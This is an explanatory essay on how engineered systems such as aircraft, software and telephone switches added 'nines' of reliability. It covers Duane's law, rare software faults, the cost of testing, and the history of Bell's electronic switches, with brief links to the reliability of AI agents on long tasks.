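# How quickly other engineered systems added nines of reliability

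## What is a nine of reliability, and how is the pace of adding them measured?

In engineering, reliability is the chance that a system does its job over a stated time or number of uses. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) dates the first numerical measurements to just after the First World War, when engineers compared one-, two- and four-engine airplanes by accidents per hour of flight. Since then, telephone companies, internet firms, airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals, chip makers, other manufacturers, postal services and the builders of speech and translation software have counted their failures, with varying care. Some of these counts span decades, long enough to measure how quickly failures became rarer.

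The usual unit of reliability is the nine. A service that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. More exactly, a system with failure rate f has −log₁₀(f) nines, where f is the number of failures divided by the exposure, or the amount of use during which they occurred.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per million uses | Downtime per year |
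|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | 3.7 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | 53 minutes |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | 5.3 minutes |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 | 32 seconds |

Fractions of a nine cause some confusion. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, calls 99.95% "three and a half nines". On the logarithmic scale it is 3.3 nines, because halving a failure rate adds only 0.3 of a nine; three and a half nines would be about 99.97%. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, remark that marketers like nines because they sound impressive, and recommend calculating the downtime instead. That is good advice for describing one system, but nines are more convenient for comparing rates of improvement, because a tenfold cut in failures always adds one nine, whether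 it removes 90,000 failures per million or 9.

### Years per nine

The speed of improvement can then take the form of years per nine, the time a failure rate needs to fall tenfold. If the rate goes from f₁ to f₂ over T years,

years per nine = T ÷ log₁₀(f₁ ÷ f₂).

A failure rate that halves every ten years falls to a tenth of its starting level in about 33 years (10 ÷ log₁₀ 2 ≈ 33.2). The time needed to add a nine is therefore about 3.3 times the halving time. Few records cover exactly one tenfold fall, so most figures for years per nine are interpolations or, where the improvement was less than tenfold, extrapolations.

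The MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the risk of death in air travel fell from 1 per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, as MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Barnett sums this up as a halving every decade, which would be 33 years per nine. The first and last periods give a slightly faster pace of 30 years per nine, since the risk fell 39-fold, or 1.6 nines, in the roughly 47 years between their midpoints. Between consecutive periods, the pace ranged from 21 to 42 years per nine, so the choice of window can change the answer by a factor of two even though the risk fell in every period.

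### Chains of steps

Nines matter most when many things must all go right. According to Høyland and Rausand, the first ten V-1 missiles, which Germany developed in the Second World War, all blew up on the launching pad or came down too soon in the English Channel, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician consulting on the missile, found the reason. If a system works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. With n parts that each work with probability p, the system works with probability pⁿ. Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that however good the parts are, a system with enough of them will be unreliable.

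The same rule applies to a task made of steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Adding one nine to each step, making it 99.9% reliable, raises the probability to about 90%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
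| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As a rule of thumb, the table's diagonals show that each extra nine per step allows a chain to be ten times as long with the same success rate. A 100-step chain therefore has about two fewer nines than each of its steps, as long as failures of the whole chain remain uncommon. For a 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.99% of the time.

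This arithmetic is a large part of why people now ask about nines in AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks step by step with little supervision. Andrej Karpathy, who led work on self-driving at Tesla, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that getting from a demo to a product is a "march of nines". How long it takes to add those nines affects when people can leave agents to work unchecked.

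Lusser's rule assumes that failures are independent, and in agents they are not. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a single wrong step makes the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and argued that correlation between errors makes long tasks exponentially more likely to fail. The finding may well hold, but correlation cannot explain it if the average error rate per step stays the same. A chain's failure rate cannot exceed the sum of its steps' failure rates, and when errors are rare, independent errors already bring it close to that limit. Clumping the errors together makes fewer runs fail. If runs of 100 steps contain one wrong step on average, errors scattered at random spoil 63% of the runs, while errors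 in clumps of ten spoil only 10%.

If the step failure rate rises during a run, long runs will fail more often than the rule predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, though some of that drop presumably comes from early mistakes carried forward rather than new ones. But a wrong step doesn't always make a task fail, because software agents often recover when the programs they run return an error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, seems about right in calling independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

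### Time, uses and units

Industries measure reliability in different ways. For telephone exchanges and websites, the usual measure is availability, the share of time they work. For airlines and speech recognizers, it is failures per use, such as deaths per boarding or wrong words per word spoken. Factories count defects per unit made.

Even for a single service, the share of time it is up can differ from the share of uses that succeed. A service with 99.99% availability measured by time can be down for up to 52.56 minutes a year, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*. Google counts requests instead, because a service spread over the globe is nearly always up somewhere. At the same 99.99%, a system that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them. An hour's outage late at night would use up the whole year's allowance of downtime but might affect few requests.

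Availability also mixes up how often a system breaks with how long repairs take. The fraction of time a system is down is its mean repair time divided by its mean time between failures, so an operator can gain a full nine by repairing it ten times faster, even if it breaks as often as before. Saltzer and Kaashoek give the example of two systems with three nines each, one of which fails briefly every day while the other has a single eight-hour outage a year. A count of defects per unit doesn't show how often the units will fail in use. For example, a production line has about five and a half nines if 3.4 of every million gates (the elementary switching circuits on a chip) it makes are slower than specified, regardless of how often the gates fail once installed.

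So nobody can compare levels across these measures, for example to say whether a telephone switch with five nines of time is more reliable than an airline with seven nines of boardings. Even for a single system, the number of nines depends on the unit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. That is nine nines per mission, or ten nines per hour. The software reads ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a mission, so the permitted failure rate per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 14.6 nines.

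The pace of improvement does carry over from one unit to another. If programmers cut this software's failures per mission tenfold, they also cut its failures per input tenfold, because the factor of 360,000 cancels. For the same reason, we can compare the years per nine of a chip factory with those of an airline. This holds only if the conversion factor stays constant, and a gain in availability may come from faster repairs rather than fewer failures.

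### Traps in the numbers

The most common mistake is to quote an objective, the reliability a designer aims for, as if it were a measured result. The 99.95% that Google published for Compute Engine, its service for renting computers, was a target. For its office software, Google might promise customers 99.9%, set a stricter internal target, and measure a third figure in use. Only the measured figure belongs in a record of how quickly reliability improved.

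The choice of denominator can make safety appear to improve when it hasn't. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, compared nine measures of air safety and found that the danger of a flight hardly depends on its length, because most fatal accidents begin near takeoff or landing. Of 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jet flights from 1987 to 2006, only one began at cruising altitude. Deaths per passenger mile will therefore fall whenever airlines fly longer routes, even if each flight is as dangerous as before. Doubling the average route length would halve deaths per passenger mile and so add 0.3 of a nine, the same gain as ten years of progress if the death rate halves every decade.

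The definition of failure matters at least as much. Barnett reports that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents to US domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers on board fell eightfold. Both counts cover the same flights, so adjusting for traffic can't reconcile them. Counting all accidents shows a loss of at least 0.3 of a nine, while counting only the deadlier ones shows a gain of 0.9. Barnett prefers to measure the risk of death per flight, for the sensible reason that death is what passengers fear. Exclusions can have a similar effect and are harder to notice. Google at one time left scheduled maintenance of its advertising site out of the unplanned downtime it tracked, which was reasonable because advertisers mostly worked in business hours. But if an operator starts excluding maintenance halfway through a series, the number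 of nines rises even though customers face as much downtime as before.

Some failure rates are too low to measure from the available data. After N uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ N, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred trials without a failure therefore establish a success rate of only 97%, or one and a half nines, and establishing five nines takes about 300,000. For the flight software above, Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester would wait about ten billion hours for one failure, which is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Rates this low are therefore calculated from assumptions, not observed.

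Sometimes a reliability figure has clearly been calculated rather than observed. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a typical magnetic disk sold with a "mean time to failure" of 300,000 hours, about 34 years, which is probably longer than its maker had been in business. The maker may have run 1,000 disks for 3,000 hours each, seen ten fail, and divided the 3 million total hours by ten. The result is a fair estimate of how often young disks fail, but it is useless for old ones. The same specification may give an expected working life of five years.

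Even when exposure is large, a single event can greatly change the measured rate if failures are few and come in bunches. Barnett and Reig Torra divide the world's countries into three groups. In the two safer groups, 153 passengers died in 2018–2022, 123 of them on one China Eastern flight, according to MIT News. Without that crash, the death rate for the five years would have been a fifth as high, a difference of 0.7 of a nine.

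## Why might the next nine cost more, the same or less than the last?

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He was generalizing from his time at Tesla, where the self-driving team went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, or 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. He said he didn't know the exact number and gave no failure counts, so this is an experienced engineer's impression rather than a measurement.

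If every nine takes the same amount of work, each month of work must remove the same fraction of the remaining failures. If a month's work halves the failure rate when 10,000 uses in a million fail, it must also halve the rate when only 10 in a million fail. Engineers would have to find faults as quickly as before, even though failures are a thousand times rarer, and each fix would have to remove as large a share of the remaining failures as the early fixes did.

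Work here means the hours people spend finding and fixing faults. A nine also costs money, which pays for salaries, test equipment and better parts. It needs calendar time and cumulative use too, because many faults come to light only when the system fails in use. These four quantities don't have to rise together. A firm whose fleet grows from 1,000 machines to 10,000 accumulates ten times as much use per year, so a nine that needs ten times as much use as the last one need not take any longer.

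### Duane's law

The classic evidence on cumulative use comes from the engineer J. T. Duane, who published it in 1964. His data covered hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society. In tests of this kind, engineers run a machine until it fails, find the cause, change the design and run it again. Duane divided the number of failures so far by the hours run so far, and plotted the result against the hours with both axes logarithmic. The points fell roughly on a straight line, which means that

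n(t) ÷ t = k × t⁻ᵃ,

where n(t) is the number of failures in the first t hours, k is a constant and a is the learning exponent.

Crow gave the law a statistical form in 1974, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) recounts. In his version failures arrive at random, at a rate that falls smoothly as testing goes on:

λ(t) = (1 − a) × k × t⁻ᵃ.

This current failure rate is lower than Duane's running average, which includes the early failures, but both fall with the same exponent. Crow's version lets engineers put error margins on their estimates and test whether the line fits the data. It became the US Defense Department's standard model.

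The exponent, a, is between 0.3 and 0.6 in virtually all such tests, according to *Duane plots*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. An inexperienced team, or one whose machine's failures are poorly understood, gets about 0.3, while 0.6 is close to the best anyone achieves. To cut the failure rate tenfold, cumulative use must grow 10^(1/a) times.

| Learning exponent | Growth in cumulative use per nine | Growth in total failures seen per nine | Years per nine if cumulative use doubles yearly |
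|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,150 times | 215 times | 11 |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 32 times | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 46 times | 4.6 times | 5.5 |

In NIST's worked example, a machine fails eight times in a 1,500-hour test, and by the end it runs for about 333 hours between failures. The time between failures grows in proportion to the test time raised to the power 0.437. To add one more nine, or reach 3,330 hours between failures, the test would have to be 194 times as long. That is 291,000 hours, or 33 years of continuous running on one machine.

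Most products don't wait that long, because many copies run at once and the number of copies grows. If cumulative use grows by a factor G every year, the failure rate falls by a factor Gᵃ every year, and

years per nine = 1 ÷ (a × log₁₀ G).

A failure rate can fall at a steady pace for decades even if each nine needs 100 times the use of the last, as long as use keeps growing exponentially. The pace depends heavily on how fast use grows. At an exponent of 0.5, a product gains a nine in 6.6 years if its cumulative use doubles every year, but in 48 years if its use grows 10% a year. If use levels off, a product with the equivalent of ten years' use behind it needs another 990 years to gain a nine.

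If every failure takes an engineer about the same time to investigate and fix, effort follows the table's third column. At an exponent of 0.5, total failures, and therefore total work, must grow tenfold for each nine. Equal work per nine would need an exponent of 1, where the failure rate is inversely proportional to cumulative use and each tenfold increase in use produces the same number of new failures. The top of NIST's range is well below 1, so on Duane's evidence Karpathy's rule of equal work per nine is optimistic.

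Duane's law may be too simple. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, fits a different pattern to 14 sets of test data. In nine of them, the cumulative failure rate fell roughly as 1/t, faster than NIST's range, and then improvement stopped at a failure rate that was still substantial. Four sets showed no improvement. Growth typically took only six failures, which is not many to fit a curve to, but the pattern is plausible. It would mean that early nines take less testing than Duane's law implies, and that past a certain point more testing of the same kind would not improve reliability.

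The law also holds only for the conditions of the test. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers first test and fix a system in the cold. When they move it into the heat, its measured reliability may drop, even though it has fewer faults than before.

### Rare faults

The usual explanation for diminishing returns is that faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, and fixing them helps a lot. The remaining faults seldom cause failures, so they take longer to find and removing them gains less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. That corresponds to a learning exponent of about 0.53,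 at which each nine multiplies the number of failures to investigate by about eight.

The best-known figures on rare faults come from Edward Adams, who in 1984 published a study of nine of IBM's most widely used software products. He traced reported failures to their causes and estimated how often each fault would trouble a single user. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint his results, which were strikingly similar across the nine products. The averages were:

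| Years of use before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each surface only once in 5,000 years of use. Adams could see them because so many customers ran the software, and across 5,000 machines such a fault appears about once a year. The two rarest groups of faults account for 61.6% of the fixes and 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent account for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures.

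The table gives a rough estimate of how many fixes each nine takes. If programmers could fix the most troublesome faults first, and every fix worked, the first nine would take about 16% of the fixes and the second another 48%, three times as many. The third would take only another 32%, because most of the faults would already be fixed. But most of those fixes would be for the 5,000-year faults, so the effort would shift from fixing faults to finding them. Real programs may also contain even rarer faults that no customer had yet reported.

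Fixes can also introduce new faults. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that in most cases the cause of a failure had entered the program during an attempt to fix another failure. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from the same study that some large systems reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. More patching then adds no nines, however much is spent on it.

Karpathy's rule has some support in figures that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan on six programs. They fitted a line on which every bug removed cuts the failure rate by the same factor. On that line, a nine takes between 0.6 and 4.2 fixes, depending on the program, and the number doesn't rise as reliability improves. But the line is too optimistic for the one program whose data they print in full. Between the first bug removed and the third, its failure rate per input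 fell from 98% to 0.26%, a gain of 2.6 nines, but the next three fixes together gained only half a nine. And even if the number of fixes per nine stays constant, the time needed to find each bug grows tenfold with every nine. To bring that program to the standard for flight software, a tester would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

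### The cost of proof

Showing that a system has reached a nine takes testing beyond the work of reaching it. After n uses without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small, and this drops to 5% when np is about 3. Demonstrating each further nine therefore takes ten times as many failure-free uses, however good the engineers are. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then change the software to fix the fault, they can no longer be sure that the earlier uses count, since the fix may have introduced a new fault.

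Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by another route. In their example, an observer with no prior opinion about a program who has watched it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. Even odds of a billion more hours therefore require first watching it run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failing. Someone who is willing to test for only 1,000 hours but wants to end up expecting a million must already believe the program is about that reliable before testing it.

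A good track record could in principle justify such a belief, but only after many successes. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes give one nine of confidence, and 98 give two.

Butler and Finelli consider statistical testing infeasible for software that responds to events in real time and must fail less than about once in ten million hours, a range they call ultrareliability. Programs that read inputs less often can be tested much faster. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing for flight software shrink to 32 years for a program that reads one input an hour, and to 16 months for one that reads one a day. Butler and Finelli consider even these figures optimistic, because such programs usually take longer to process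 each input, and checking the answer may take longer still.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found that the basic problem remained. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but a long simulation is only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that checks the results. Reliability targets had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail once in ten million demands, while the one proposed for a newer British design was allowed one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much someone will pay. Claims beyond that limit remain a problem for regulators. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators'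 plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

Wide use solves the statistical problem, but only after many people already depend on the software. A million copies in constant use would accumulate three billion hours in about four months, enough to bound the failure rate at one per billion hours if none of them failed.

### How a nine can get cheaper

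Duane's law describes programs in which engineers mostly repair the failures they see. A change of architecture can instead remove a whole class of failure at once, however many faults the class contains. The gain depends on the class's share of the remaining failures. Removing a class behind 90% of them adds a full nine, but removing one behind half of them adds only 0.3. Adding the next nine as easily requires another class that dominates the failures that are left. Using duplicate parts that vote or take over is one such change of architecture, though Butler and Finelli warn that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

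A new way of working can have a similar effect. Cobb and Mills wanted programmers to prove by logical argument that each part of a program meets its specification, instead of running it and patching whatever breaks. They report that this leaves two to five faults per thousand lines for later stages of development, against 10 to 30 for the usual method, and raises productivity three- to fivefold. That would add 0.7 to 0.8 of a nine for less work than before. Their main example is the software of an IBM typewriter, which had millions of users and no reported failure in six years. But Mills had helped to invent the method, the projects were a selected sample, and Adams's table shows that a count of faults is a poor predictor of failures in use. The figures therefore show only that more reliability can sometimes take less work.

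Better measurement can also reduce the work needed to add a nine. Testers often try to cover every path through a program, which makes them as likely to find a fault that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use as one that causes failures often. Cobb and Mills propose choosing tests at random in proportion to how people use the program. From Adams's figures they calculate that the next fix would then improve the time between failures 21 times as much as a fix found by covering every path. This advantage shrinks to roughly threefold once programmers have removed the four most frequent groups of fault, because the faults that remain differ less in how often they cause failures.

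Software makers also increasingly find defects through error reports from customers (August and Niculescu, 2013). If engineers used to hear of one failure in ten and now hear of them all, they learn as much from one hour of use as they once did from ten, so they reach each later nine after a tenth of the use it would otherwise have needed. But at an exponent of 0.5, each nine still takes 100 times as much use as the last.

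Patel put a version of the architectural argument to Karpathy. He said that much of the work on self-driving went into perception and coping with unfamiliar situations, and that language models already have those abilities. Putting AI into a new kind of job might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced, because the models still make mistakes and have many gaps to fill, though he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. Patel's point seems right about the first one or two nines, which a general model may bring to many tasks at once. It is weaker for later nines, where the remaining failures may have many rare, unrelated causes.

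## How did telephone switches reach five nines, and did callers get them?

A telephone switch is the machine in an exchange that connects one caller's line to another's. Until the 1960s American switches were electromechanical, making each connection with relays and other moving contacts. They worked so dependably that the Bell System, the AT&T group that ran most American telephones, took them as the standard for the computerized switches that came next. Bell wanted a computerized switch to be down for at most two hours in 40 years. Kuhn (1997) notes in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* that AT&T held its switches to this objective for several decades.

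Two hours of downtime in 40 years is three minutes a year, or 5.7 millionths of the time. That is 5.2 nines of availability, slightly stricter than the five nines that telephone switches became known for. Bell also limited the share of calls a switch could mishandle. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) gives that limit as 0.01%, or four nines per call, though the original objective in 1964 was 0.02%.

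Bell was therefore trying to keep the nines it had, not to add any. Even that was hard, because an electronic switch put the whole exchange under one fast processor, and a single bad component could stop every call. In an electromechanical exchange, many separate circuits shared control, so most faults affected few calls.

### Two processors in step

Bell's first commercial electronic switch, the No. 1 ESS ("electronic switching system"), went into service in Succasunna, New Jersey, on May 30, 1965, after 20 years of research and development, according to the Bell Laboratories Record (1965). Its processor contained about 12,000 logic gates, wired from individual transistors and diodes. The designers expected such a processor to fail once every 360 to 1,800 hours.

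Suppose a processor failed every 1,200 hours and each repair took two hours. Over 40 years, it would be down for about 580 hours. If the exchange had two processors that failed independently, and either could run it alone, both would be down together for only about one hour. By this calculation, the second processor raised availability from 2.8 nines to 5.6. The designers could allow about an hour of downtime from processor failures, since the two-hour limit on downtime covered the whole switch.

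The calculation holds only if the switch detects a fault at once and a technician repairs it quickly. According to Toy, both processors in No. 1 ESS ran the same program in step, driven by one clock, while circuits compared selected groups of 24 bits in each 5.5-microsecond cycle. A mismatch showed that one processor was wrong, but not which one, so it interrupted call handling and started a program that identified the faulty half of the system and took it out of service. A diagnostic program then looked for the defective circuit board.

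When the processor in charge was too damaged to make that decision, a timer ran out and special circuits began trying other combinations of processor, memory and connecting wires. Each combination had to get through a test program arranged as a maze with only one correct path. With six duplicated units, there were 64 possible combinations.

Bell's engineers also deliberately put more than 50,000 known faults into the central control of a trial exchange in Morris, Illinois, which opened in 1959, and recorded the diagnostic program's output for each. They sorted the results into a kind of dictionary, which technicians could use to match a set of test results to the few boards likely to have caused it. For No. 1 ESS, they replaced each circuit board in turn with a device that imitated every possible single fault on it. This exposed faults that the switch failed to detect or recover from, and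 the engineers corrected the design.

In the programs that Duane studied, engineers had to wait for a machine to fail before they could learn from it. Engineers who insert faults deliberately don't have to wait, though they can insert only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Avoiding the wait matters a great deal when the objective is three minutes of downtime a year.

### What happened in service

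The early exchanges had many outages. Toy attributes them to software and hardware flaws that only field experience could eliminate, and to maintenance staff who were new to the machine. The outage rate fell over more than a decade as engineers fixed most of the bugs and improved the diagnostic programs. By 1978 more than 1,000 No. 1 ESS systems served over 15 million subscribers, so a flaw found in one exchange could be fixed in many.

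The causes of the remaining downtime were not the ones the designers had planned for. Before Bell had much field data, it usually put all downtime down to hardware. Toy's breakdown of the outages due to processors is quite different:

| Cause | Share of downtime | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Failed recovery | 35% | The switch doesn't notice a fault, or can't assemble a working system around it |
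| Human procedure | 30% | A technician repairing the standby processor pulls a board from the working one |
| Hardware | 20% | Both copies of a unit are broken at once |
| Software | 15% | A program error corrupts the memory |

The two-processor calculation covers only the hardware row. If hardware failures alone had used up the whole downtime allowance, total downtime would have been five times the objective, a loss of 0.7 of a nine.

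Bell's next big switch, the No. 4 ESS, missed the objective by about that much. It was a long-distance switch that entered service in Chicago in January 1976. In the first quarter of 1980, Bell's engineers measured downtime at a rate of 9.9 hours in 40 years, or 15 minutes a year, which is 4.5 nines. Nearly two-thirds of the downtime came from human error, software and other causes that the reliability model had not represented directly. Planned program updates accounted for about one of the 9.9 hours. Downtime had been falling since 1976, but Bell had also begun to review whether two hours in 40 years was the right objective. The switch did well by other measures, and cut off 0.18 calls in 10,000 against an allowance of 1.25.

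AT&T's 5ESS, which entered service in Seneca, Illinois, in March 1982, dealt with the recovery problem by making failures smaller. *The 5ESS Switching System* (1985), a special issue of AT&T's technical journal, explains that the switch consists of modules with their own processors, so one module can restart while the others go on connecting calls. Each module has five levels of recovery. The mildest resumes the program where it stopped and loses no calls, while the most drastic clears every call in the module. The switch moves to a more drastic level only when a milder one has failed.

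Before handing a 5ESS switch over to a telephone company, AT&T turned off one side of all the duplicated controllers for an hour, then the other side, with simulated calls running throughout. An optional test put the switch in a plastic tent at 118°F (48°C) for four hours. In early field use, most circuit boards needed replacing about as often as expected, but several types that connect customers' lines failed more often, and AT&T had to improve their design, manufacture and testing. The engineers counted restarts and board replacements rather than minutes of downtime, so these results can't be converted into nines.

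Better figures come from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Kraushaar (1998), in *Quality of Service for the Local Operating Companies*, compiled measured downtime for the seven regional Bell companies, GTE and Sprint, which together had almost 16,000 local switches of all makes and ages. Weighting each company by its number of switches, or of lines for the last row, gives these averages:

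| | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average downtime per switch (seconds a year) | 262 | 272 | 225 |
| Best company | 39 | 46 | 47 |
| Worst company | 468 | 438 | 361 |
| Companies within Bell's 180 seconds, of nine | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minutes a year lost per line to unscheduled switch outages of over two minutes | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The average local switch therefore exceeded five nines, at about 5.1, although most companies still missed Bell's stricter objective. Kraushaar acknowledges that the data have some flaws. For 1996, for example, one company listed 1,010 switches with downtime out of a total of 872.

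Downtime fell from 15 minutes a year for the No. 4 ESS in 1980 to about four minutes for the average local switch in the mid-1990s. That is a gain of a little over half a nine, at a rate of 29 years per nine. This estimate is rough because it compares one model of long-distance switch with a mixture of local ones. It also leaves out the early years of each model, when engineers fixed most of the bugs and progress was probably much faster.

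The causes of downtime seem to have changed little. In 1995, procedural errors accounted for 34% of unscheduled downtime, weighted by the number of lines affected, hardware for 27% and software design for 14%. These shares are close to Toy's, even though the FCC's list has no separate entry for failed recovery. The figure for procedural errors is shaky, however, because one company, Ameritech, accounted for two-thirds of that downtime.

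### The AT&T failure of January 1990

A duplicate processor protects against a fault in one processor but protects little against an error in the program, because both processors run the same program. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables both.

In January 1990 a software fault spread through AT&T's national network. Kuhn traces the failure to interactions between systems meant to keep information about a failed switch consistent. Exchanging this information normally lets a network route calls around a broken switch, but here the exchange carried the trouble from switch to switch. Spare equipment running the same software did not help.

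Local switches in the territories of Bell Atlantic and Pacific Telesis also failed in 1990 and 1991. Kraushaar points out that newer technology had concentrated traffic on fewer, larger switches, so outages, though rare, could have serious consequences. Average downtime per switch doesn't capture this. Ten exchanges that fail on ten different days have the same average as ten that fail together, but when they fail together, people can't call the next town for help either.

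### Did callers get five nines?

From 1992 the FCC required telephone companies to report every outage that affected more than 30,000 customers. Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, went through the reports from April 1992 to March 1994 and sorted the outages by cause. He measured the size of each outage by multiplying its length in minutes by the number of customers it affected.

| Cause | Outages | Customer-minutes (millions) | Share of customer-minutes |
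|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 7,527 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 3,124 | 18% |
| Errors by outsiders, mostly cut cables | 73 | 2,416 | 14% |
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 2,349 | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 1,211 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 356 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 111 | 1% |
| Total | 303 | 17,093 | 100% |

Although the switches ran on millions of lines of code, software caused only 14% of the outages and 2% of the lost customer-minutes. Its share of customer-minutes was smaller because most software failures were short. Of the 44 software failures, 31 happened in recovery mode, which fits Toy's view that recovery is the hardest thing a switch does.

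Kuhn also states that the network's availability averaged better than 99.999% in these two years, but his table contradicts this. The nine companies in Kraushaar's data had 142.4 million lines in 1995. At five nines, that many lines would lose about 1.5 billion customer-minutes in two years, but the table adds up to 17.1 billion. That is an hour per line per year, or 99.989% availability, just under four nines.

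The number of lines is for a slightly later date and leaves out the smaller companies, but no plausible correction could close the gap. For Kuhn's claim to hold, the United States would have needed 1.6 billion telephone lines. A better objection is that the reports count every customer served by an overloaded facility, even though calls in progress continue and only some new ones fail. Leaving out overloads reduces the loss to 34 minutes a year, or 4.2 nines. But the table omits every outage that affected fewer than 30,000 customers, so the true loss from other causes was larger. The figure comes close to five nines, at 5.5 minutes a year, only if we count just hardware and software failures. Kuhn doesn't show how he arrived at his number, but it describes the equipment much better than the service callers received.

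The telephone companies never promised callers five nines. Kuhn reports that Bellcore, their joint research company, had an availability objective of 99.93% for local networks. That allows a little over six hours of downtime a year, about 120 times as much as Bell allowed a switch. Adding a sixth nine to the switch would have taken a good deal of engineering and saved the caller less than three minutes of downtime a year.

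Most of a caller's trouble came from the local line rather than the switch. In 1995 the nine companies confirmed about 15 faults per 100 lines. If each fault had cut off a line for a day, the average customer would have lost 3.7 hours of service a year, about 85 times as much as they lost to unscheduled switch outages. Many of the faults, though, would have been crackling or other partial faults.

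Reliability was lower still when measured by calls instead of time. In early 1980, about 1% of domestic calls attempted through No. 4 ESS exchanges ended in a tone or a recorded announcement, although some of those callers had presumably dialed a number that didn't exist. The No. 4 ESS itself caused almost none of these failures. Most arose earlier in the call's path, and the type of local exchange made a large difference. In big cities with newer exchanges, 0.2% to 0.3% of calls got the tone that tells a caller to try again, compared with 2% to 3% where the exchanges were of older types. Callers may therefore have gained about one nine from newer exchanges, partly because these screened out faults in the outside wiring. Mobile and internet calls depend on even more things outside the switch, such as radio coverage and home routers, so a switch's nines are an even poorer guide to how often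 those calls succeed.

### What the nines cost

The processor was only a small part of the price of a large exchange, so duplicating it added little to the total, and Toy describes cost as secondary in the design of No. 1 ESS. Cost mattered more when Bell turned to smaller exchanges, which had fewer customers to share it. The No. 2 ESS, for 1,000 to 10,000 lines, had to be just as reliable as the No. 1, but its central control had less than half as many gates, and it compared its two processors at a single point instead of many.

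Later switches needed less duplicate hardware for the same protection. The No. 1A processor had up to 20 blocks of program memory but only two spares, rather than a duplicate for each block. If a block failed, the switch could load its contents from disk into a spare in less than a second. In the No. 3A processor, designed for small rural exchanges, each half checked itself, so the two no longer had to run in step and the switch could immediately identify the faulty one.

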